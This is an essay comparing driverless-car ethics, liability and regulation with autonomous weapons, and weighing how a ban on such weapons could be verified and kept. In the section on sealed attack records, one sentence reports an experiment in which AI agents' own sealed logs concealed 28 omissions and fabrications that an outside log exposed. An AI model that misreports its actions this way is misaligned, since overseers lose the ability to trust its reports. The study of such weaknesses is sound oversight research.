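Philosophers have written a great deal about cars that must choose between victims. The usual model is the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* reports that in 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive said the company's cars would protect their occupants first, but the company retreated after an outcry. Yet the article also cites research in *Science* showing that people approve in principle of cars that save as many lives as possible, but want their own car to put its occupants first.

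*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* doubts that these puzzles have taught anyone anything about ethics or about programming cars. They also represent driving poorly, because a car that detects a dilemma early enough to compare its options can usually brake in time to avoid it.

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. The ninth strictly prohibits distinguishing between possible victims of an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting one victim against another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who create the risk must not sacrifice those who take no part in it. The German parliament wrote the ban on weighing lives by personal features into road traffic law in 2021.

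A weapon that uses a target profile sorts people by what its sensors can detect about them and kills those who match. The German rule prohibits such sorting for driverless cars, but it cannot simply carry over to war, because the law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. A weapon that made no distinction between a rifleman and a child would be far worse than one that did.

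The idea behind the rule does carry over to weapons. Nobody's life should count for less because of what they are, so a weapon may select people as targets only by features that show what they are doing or what role they have taken on. An enemy uniform meets this condition, but body heat does not. Under the rule's last clause, passengers who choose to travel may not save themselves by shifting the danger to a pedestrian. An army that sends machines to spare its soldiers has no better claim to shift the risk to villagers.

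It is acceptable for both cars and weapons to classify people in order to take more care. A car that recognises a child beside the road can slow down because children sometimes run out. The German rule does not forbid this, since it applies only to accidents that can no longer be avoided.

*Autonomy Is the New Black*, a paper from Canada's military college, observes that people debate how to program cars ethically but debate whether to build autonomous weapons at all. This looks like the double standard that Dombrovszki complains of. It is partly justified, because a car has to choose whom to harm only when its ordinary work has gone wrong, whereas choosing whom to kill is the only ordinary work of an anti-personnel weapon. A driverless taxi would still take people home if engineers left out the instructions for choosing victims.

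### Who answers for a crash

When a driverless car kills someone by mistake, there may be nobody to blame, for the reasons Matthias and Sparrow gave. Dombrovszki is right that this responsibility gap is the same in theory as the one for autonomous weapons. Philosophers who write about driverless cars argue about whether the manufacturer or the owner should take responsibility, and few conclude that the cars should be banned.

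Lawmakers have been able to close much of the responsibility gap by providing for compensation. Under a British act of 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so the family does not have to identify the software fault. Under a 2024 act, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, a company must answer for each self-driving system, and the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. Withholding safety information from the regulator is a crime, and a more serious one if somebody dies as a result. Independent inspectors can investigate accidents to prevent future ones, without assigning blame.

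American courts have relied more on product liability. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, and drove through a junction into a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Autopilot only assists a driver, who has to keep watching the road, and McGee had his foot on the accelerator. Even so, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible in August 2025. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million to punish the company, which said it would appeal.

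The verdict shows that a court can divide responsibility between a person and the maker of a machine, which Sparrow's argument about weapons treats as almost impossible. But the case took six years, and it needed a judge with power over both sides and data from the car's computer, which an outside expert recovered after Tesla had said it could not find the data. The family of someone killed by an enemy drone is unlikely to have such a judge or such evidence.

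Criminal law has handled such cases less well. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver is a fair example of Elish's "moral crumple zone", one that arose with cars before any arose with autonomous weapons.

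Regulators can also act against a driverless car company without waiting for a court, whereas no outside authority can ground an army's drones. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, misclassified the collision, and tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about twenty feet. California withdrew Cruise's permits within weeks. According to Scientific American, an internal review found serious problems with the company's safety culture and its dealings with officials. Cruise later paid a criminal fine for a false report.

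### Why money may settle a crash but not a killing in war

Since 1974, New Zealand has largely replaced lawsuits over accidental injury with a public fund that pays whether or not anyone was at fault. Most people there seem to find this tolerable. A similar fund for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons would be better than nothing, but there are reasons to doubt it would satisfy the victims' families.

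In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher suggested that someone who imposes a risk on others owes them more if they do not impose a similar risk on him. Drivers expose each other to roughly equal risks, and each accepts the danger from others in return for the freedom to drive. But a farmer under the flight path of a foreign army's drones gets nothing in return for the danger, and poses no danger to the people who sent them.

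People may also assume that someone killed in war deserved it, which nobody assumes about a pedestrian hit by a taxi. A man selected by a weapon may be recorded as an enemy fighter. His family may want that record corrected more than they want compensation, and only an investigation can correct it.

Autonomous weapons also lack insurance. Insurers can price robotaxi coverage because they know the miles driven and the claims made, though even then *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* treats a move into new driving conditions as a separate problem. Ordinary policies exclude war, where losses come all at once and past years are a poor guide. An army faces nothing like the rising premiums that a carmaker with a dangerous product does, unless a treaty makes it pay.

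The contrast is one of degree. The jury in the Benavides case awarded mostly punitive damages, so it did not consider compensation enough for that crash either.

### Handing control back to a person

Some cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers in a simulator took between 2 and 26 seconds to do so when there was no emergency. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 800 metres in 26 seconds.

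The German commission therefore wanted engineers to make abrupt handovers virtually unnecessary. The British act addresses the same problem by setting out when the person becomes responsible. The car must give the person enough time to take over, and must deal safely with the situation if they fail to respond. They become responsible for the driving only after that time has passed, so a company whose car drives into a dangerous situation cannot blame a passenger who had one second to react.

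A weapons treaty could borrow this rule. An operator who can veto an attack should answer for failing to do so only if he had enough time and information to decide. If he does not respond, the machine should do whatever is safest. A car should stop, and a drone over a road should not attack. But if the drone attacks only when the operator responds, his veto has become a requirement that he approve each attack, and the drone is no longer an autonomous weapon.

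The rule would not suit missile defence, where people have to make their decisions beforehand, as the engineers of a fully driverless taxi do.

### Who consents and who bears the risk

A passenger who orders a robotaxi chooses the destination and accepts the risks, but pedestrians have not agreed to those risks. They are still safer than before, since Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes where human drivers would have injured them in 93. They can also vote for a council or legislature that wants to remove the cars. A few of the people driverless cars kill would have survived if humans had been driving, but nobody can know beforehand who they will be, so everyone on the street has reason to welcome the change.

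This argument could apply to civilians in a war if the weapons were shown to reduce the danger to them. It is strongest where a government uses autonomous weapons on its own territory. Ukrainians near the front can, at least in principle, hold their government to account for the risks it takes with their lives, and they stand to gain if the drones stop the Russian advance. Civilians under a foreign army's drones have no such influence, and the machines mainly save the lives of that army's own soldiers.

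Enemy soldiers are the hardest case to compare because they have no counterpart on the road. They have accepted the risk of attack in a way that pedestrians have not, though conscripts have hardly done so freely. A soldier who surrenders regains the protection owed to a bystander, but his safety then depends entirely on whether the weapon detects his surrender.

### Two sets of talks in Geneva

The United Nations' forum on vehicle regulations, which also meets in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents them as a way to prevent a patchwork of national rules. Countries approved the same text under two treaties. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted on it, unanimously in favour. Cars made under that agreement in one country can be sold in the others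 without further checks. The vote under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition, had thirteen votes in favour, including those of the United States, Canada and China. Officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. They do not cover systems that only assist a driver, such as the one in the Benavides case.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, the rules rely on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough to sell. They set no maximum crash rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) states that the manufacturer must also run a safety management system, test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after release. CTV News reports that auditors check the manufacturer's safety processes and that the car must record and store safety data.

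Three months later, the expert group on autonomous weapons dropped traceability, reliability and fresh reviews of modified weapons from its text, even though the text was not binding. The United States voted for the car rules and helped to cut the weapons text. The group's consensus rule does not fully explain the difference, because the 1998 vehicle agreement also requires consensus among the countries voting.

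Trade explains more of the difference in how cars and weapons are regulated. Carmakers wanted common rules so that they could sell the same car everywhere, and every government wants the cars on its roads to be safe for everyone. Armies want weapons that are dangerous to the enemy, and fear that a test report would show the enemy how to escape them. That is a good reason to keep some details secret, but not to go without a safety case, since a ministry could require one from its suppliers without publishing it.

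### Which arguments carry over

| Argument against autonomous weapons | Does it also count against driverless cars? | Difference that decides |
|---|---|---|
| They will kill people by mistake | Yes, until data show that they kill fewer than people do | Waymo has counted miles and crashes, and few people try to deceive its cars |
| Moral judgement does not fit into rules | Yes | None in principle, though a car in doubt can usually brake |
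| A machine cannot act for the right reasons | Weakly | A car chooses a victim only when something has gone wrong, while an anti-personnel weapon does so whenever it works |
| A profile reduces people to sensor readings | No, if the car does not rank victims | A car detects people to avoid them |
| Nobody answers for a wrongful death | Yes in theory, much less in practice | Insurers, courts and regulators can reach the company |
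| People cannot step in fast enough | Yes | A car can stop safely without them, but a weapon may attack by default |
| The victims never agreed to the risk | Partly | Pedestrians become safer and can vote, while civilians under foreign drones have no say |
| Criminals or hackers could misuse them | Yes | None in kind, so both need security and a rule that covers misuse |

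## Making a ban that can be verified and will last

Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons object that cheating would be easy and that only honest governments would comply, because no regulator can ground an army's drones as it can a fleet of robotaxis.

Suppose two neighbouring states join a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Each owns 50,000 drones that search for armoured vehicles, which the treaty allows. One state also keeps a memory card in a safe, with a target profile of a man on foot. Inspectors visit its depots every year and find nothing wrong. The night before it invades, its soldiers load the profile onto the drones, which makes them illegal. The honest neighbour has to respond with piloted drones but doesn't have enough pilots.

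The physicist Jürgen Altmann supports a ban but accepts much of this. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), he points out that an army could let inspectors read its code, then upload a different version once they had left. He quotes an American commission on AI, which called arms control of such weapons "currently technically unverifiable". In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues expect that five years of serious work could make rules on data centres verifiable, but would improve verification for AI weapons only from "very limited" to "limited".

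Older treaties relied on things that inspectors could measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, but no instrument can tell banned software from permitted software in this way.

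Verification need not catch every violation. The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, quoted in *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), wanted to detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. By that test, inspectors could miss forbidden software on a few drones but would have to detect the conversion of 50,000. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) argues that a militarily useful autonomous weapon needs development and testing on a scale that is hard to hide. This is persuasive for a ban on all autonomous weapons, because any trial in which a drone chose its own target would be evidence of cheating. A ban on only anti-personnel weapons is easier for governments to accept but harder to verify, because an army could openly test the same drones against vehicles and then add freely available software that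 detects people.

The honest neighbour also gives up less than the objection implies. It may still build nets, guns and interceptors against drones, and use piloted drones against infantry. It would need the defences against drones even without a treaty, since the other state would then have the same drones legally.

### What inspectors could find before a war

Harack and colleagues examine several ways to check a weapon before use. An inspector could open a drone and confirm that its software has no connection to the firing mechanism. The army could later restore the connection or have a computer elsewhere send the order to fire, although that would require a radio link, which limits the drone's range. This check suits drones that carry guns or missiles. An explosive drone attacks by flying into its target, so the check would require separating the software from the steering or the fuse.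 But separating it from the steering would also prevent it from guiding the drone to a target the pilot has chosen.

Another check is whether the drone's processor, memory or battery is too weak for it to find targets on its own. This might work for the cheapest drones, but this hardware limit would go out of date as engineers made the software more efficient. It would also rule out drones that search for tanks.

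The most ambitious proposal is to fingerprint the software. Technicians would load an approved version in a facility that both sides trust, and the drone would produce a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Inspectors could check the code at a depot, or perhaps on wreckage. Nobody is known to have built the necessary hardware, and Harack and colleagues think it might take several years. Such a system could detect the file on the memory card. But every legitimate update would need a new approval, and Ukrainian engineers retrain their software continually.

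All these checks reveal something about how a weapon works, which an enemy could use to design better decoys. Watching trials is less intrusive, and inspectors could look on site or by satellite for human-shaped dummies among the targets. But an army could move its trials indoors, or reply that it uses the dummies to test whether its drones spare people, a test that a responsible army ought to run.

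A state can demand more from a company selling it weapons than from a rival state. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises a proposal by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah for African states, which buy many of their drones abroad. Contracts would oblige suppliers to declare every autonomous function, share test evidence and report changes. Regional assessors would check the weapons at delivery and after updates, and the buyer could suspend or end the contract if the supplier's claims proved false. The African Union and nineteen African countries acquired 167 drone systems with autonomous features between 2000 and 2024, so these checks could start without a treaty. The proposal would not restrain states that build their own weapons.

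### Sealing the record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards. Their scheme, which Altmann updated in 2024, would work as follows:

1. The control station stores what the operator saw, a video of his hands on the controls, his commands, and the names of the operator and his commander.
2. A computer turns this record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the record. Nobody can work back from the hash to the record.
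3. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time. A second box on the weapon notes when it fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors request the records of some attacks, compute the hashes again and compare them.

A match shows that nobody has changed the record, and the times show whether the command came before the shot. If a share p of attacks is illegal and inspectors check n attacks at random, their chance of finding at least one illegal attack is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ukraine counted about 820,000 successful drone strikes in 2025. If 1% of that many attacks were illegal, checking 300 would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If only 82 were illegal, the same number of checks would have a 3% chance. Random checks can therefore uncover a policy of cheating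 but will usually miss isolated crimes.

An army could also leave its illegal attacks out of the records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) discusses this weakness in software that keeps a log of its own actions. In one experiment, sealing such a log revealed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, whereas a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. In a war, the enemy has something like an outside log, because it knows when and where drones hit its troops. It could name a strike and demand the army's record of it, but only if the attack left witnesses.

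Jamming is a harder problem. An explosive drone destroys its own memory, so Altmann would have it send its data to the control station before impact, but it can't do this if jamming has cut the link. Altmann acknowledges that the case of weapons that destroy themselves needs further work.

The scheme also assumes a ban on nearly all autonomous weapons, under which a human command proves that an attack was legal. A ban limited to anti-personnel weapons would allow a drone to attack a tank without such a command. The army would instead have to seal the target profile and software version at launch, and each drone would need a device to stop soldiers from changing them afterwards. A $50 device would add 10% to the cost of a $500 drone.

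Even a perfect record would fail Nitze's test, because Altmann expects inspectors to wait months, perhaps about a year, to see it. Sealed records might deter an officer who fears a trial, but inspectors would see them too late to warn the neighbour in the example.

### Size, parts and wreckage

A ban on all armed drones would be the easiest to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts. Altmann would prefer this, but about 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up. He suggests that states at least exchange photographs and dimensions of their drones and observe each other's manoeuvres, as European states have done with tanks. Observers could also watch for reactions too fast for a person, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than the army has operators to control. Under an anti-personnel ban, such behaviour would not prove cheating, because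 legal drones that hunt vehicles would behave the same way.

Stuart Russell wants controls on parts. He thinks nobody can prevent the code from spreading, so states should stop people from converting civilian drones in very large numbers (Russell, 2022). He told Breaking Defense that no agency could find everyone who builds a few weapons, but that inspections like those for chemical weapons could detect secret mass production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the chemical weapons inspection system as combining lists of dangerous chemicals with annual declarations, site visits and samples.

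Drones are harder to control in this way because so much of their production is legitimate. War on the Rocks contrasts missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A drone factory is more like the fermenter. Electronics also get past export controls, and Ukrainian investigators keep finding Western chips in Russian drones despite sanctions. Explosive charges and detonators would be better to control, since farmers and photographers do not need them in their drones. Controlling them would hinder armed groups much more than states, which make their own.

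After a suspicious attack, investigators can examine wreckage, interview survivors and collect videos. The accused army will probably say that a pilot chose the target. Sealed records would be most useful here, because the army could prove its claim by producing one, and refusing to do so would count against it.

A treaty on autonomous weapons should give its investigators the power to announce who broke it from the start, and require only a majority vote to send them. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN-backed inquiry that had blamed Syria's government for a sarin attack. The next year, the parties to the chemical weapons treaty voted to let the treaty's own organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

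### The record of earlier bans

| | Blinding lasers (1995) | Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Chemical weapons (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low | Moderate, higher on long land borders | Low against protected troops |
| Timing | Before widespread use | After decades of use | After decades of use |
| Checks | None | National reports and monitoring by campaigners | Declarations, inspections and samples |
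| Violations by parties | No confirmed use in war | A few, including Yemen in 2011 | Syria, and poisonings that Western governments blame on Russia |
| Withdrawals | None | Five | None |

Gubrud and Altmann note that the ban on blinding lasers has held without any verification. The best explanation is that armies had other ways to defeat soldiers and did not yet rely on them. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections either, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme after joining it. So verification alone doesn't explain why bans succeed or fail.

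Inspection did help with chemical weapons. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes that states had declared, but Syria had declared only part of its stock. The treaty lets any party demand a surprise inspection of another, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) none has ever taken place. A government that demands one makes a public accusation and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Random inspections would avoid this because no government would have to accuse another.

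Robert Trager, who co-wrote the Harack study, argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* that major powers do not generally give up militarily important technologies for which they have no substitute, and that they rely on verification only when undetected cheating would do them little harm. He would rather try to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. His argument is strong against a total ban, because nothing can replace autonomy in missile defence. It is weaker against a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, because piloted drones are a fairly good substitute as long as an army has enough pilots.

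Uppsala University (2026) argues that verification requires rivals to trust each other at a time when both are highly vulnerable, and that this time has passed. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026 without a successor. But the superpowers agreed to inspect each other's missiles in 1987 largely because they did not trust each other. Both wanted fewer missiles then, whereas Russia and the United States have shown no comparable wish to limit autonomous weapons.

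### Leaving the landmine treaty

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and they said they might need mines to stop an invasion. Finland had joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the landmine treaty, so the threat alone does not explain the withdrawals, though Norway's border is much shorter than Finland's.

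Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty requires six months' notice and a state at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. A rule against leaving during a war may keep a government formally inside a treaty it no longer obeys.

A ban on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way. A state that wants mines because it has a long border and few soldiers will want anti-personnel drones for the same reason. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found in confidential interviews that some states did not want to accept tighter limits than their present or future enemies. Still, about 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, and none of the five that left has abandoned the bans on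 chemical weapons or blinding lasers.

Drafters can partly answer the complaint that a ban disadvantages only the states that obey it. Under the weapons convention, a protocol generally binds its parties only towards each other and towards enemies that accept and apply it. If Ukraine joined a protocol and Russia did not, Ukraine could still use the forbidden weapons against Russia, unless the protocol said otherwise. Neither the landmine treaty nor the ICRC's proposed ban, which applies "in all circumstances", makes such an exception.

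A reciprocal ban, which would bind a state only against enemies that also accept it, would be easier for Ukraine or Poland to join. But a surrendering soldier or a passing farmer would then lose protection if Russia refused to join. A compromise would make the ban on anti-personnel weapons unconditional, but apply the rule limiting targets to "military objectives by nature" only against enemies that also accept it. Ukraine could then keep using Hornet drones against requisitioned vans until Russia joined.

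### Who would join what

One option is a protocol adopted by consensus, which the expert group now has until 2028 to develop. Its main advantage is that Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel are all taking part in the talks. But any of them can block the text, and each state decides separately whether to join a protocol, so one of them could weaken it, let it pass and then stay out. The protocol might attract many members because it requires little of them.

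Supporters could try to avoid the consensus rule. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a majority of the convention's parties, at least 65, can call a negotiating conference under Article 8. The 70 parties that were ready to negotiate by September would be enough, if nearly all accepted this route. But calling a conference might not remove the veto, because Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

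**A treaty among willing states** would follow the example of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Le Poidevin's *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026) reports that Robert in den Bosch mentioned the risk of such a breakaway treaty in March. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand would be likely members, probably with much of Latin America and Africa. Ukraine's membership is less certain. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), a Ukrainian report, lists it among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, but that is not a promise to join a treaty without Russia.

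Even if the main military powers did not join, such a treaty could still forbid its members to make, buy, host or finance the weapons, or to sell parts for them. It might also influence non-members. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. However, it approved sending such mines to Ukraine in 2024, which shows that this influence has limits. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also do little to protect a country that a non-member invades.

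Most of the diplomats Blanchard and Goussac interviewed wanted to exhaust the UN routes first. Several were wary of repeating the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, and some regretted that states had drafted it so hastily. But others said disarmament has often begun with pressure from campaigners and a minority of states.

**A General Assembly process** would let a majority open negotiations and adopt a text. The best precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted the same text a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The major arms exporters had helped to write it, but Russia never signed it and the United States never ratified it, while China joined in 2020. An Assembly treaty on autonomous weapons could also cover police and border forces, which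 the weapons convention does not. Far fewer states would probably join it than the 163 that voted for the October resolution, because voting for negotiations commits a government to very little.

**A non-binding code** does not always attract the states that refuse a treaty, though that is its purpose. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a joint declaration, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Some of Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees also feared that governments would treat a declaration as the end of the process. A code could still help with technical matters such as test methods and warnings between navies, where states gain from cooperating even with rivals.

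**National rules alone** need no other country's consent. Major Kathleen McKendrick of the British army argued in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* that responsible states already control how they buy and use weapons, and that existing law effectively prohibits machines whose effects nobody can predict. This may be true of careful governments, but national rules provide no way to check the others.

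National laws can nevertheless go further than diplomats have. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a US Senate committee approved a text in July 2026 that would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. If the military reported honestly, the repository could supply the error rates that nobody has now. Congress could make the repository more durable than Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

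Waiting is also risky, because armies may come to depend on autonomous weapons before states agree on rules. Some of the diplomats thought that states would agree only after a notorious attack, as Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 had spurred the 2008 treaty banning them. The ban on blinding lasers suggests that weapons are easiest to give up before armies depend on them.

### What AI companies can refuse

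A company can refuse to supply its AI for autonomous weapons without waiting for a treaty. In February 2026 the American defence department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. On the 26th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them, and that Anthropic had offered to help improve it.

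The department's spokesman said it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

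These public statements and rulings show what each side demanded, but not that the department had planned to put Claude in a particular autonomous weapon. The dispute was mainly about who decides how Claude may be used. The department reasonably argued that elected governments, not suppliers, should set military policy. But a supplier may refuse to sell for a use it considers unsafe, and the government could have bought from another supplier without punishing the company.

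The limits AI companies set on military use are easy to reverse. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. A replacement supplier is usually available, as the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI showed. An army can also download open models, and a drone can recognise a lorry with a small vision program unrelated to Claude. A refusal by the leading AI companies would matter more for software that plans attacks or directs large swarms.

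The companies also have trouble checking what their customers do, as Amodei's uncertainty about Claude's role in the Minab strike showed. In 2022 six robot makers, including China's Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. Two years later, the Chinese army displayed what appeared to be a Unitree robot dog carrying a rifle. Unitree said it did not sell to the military.
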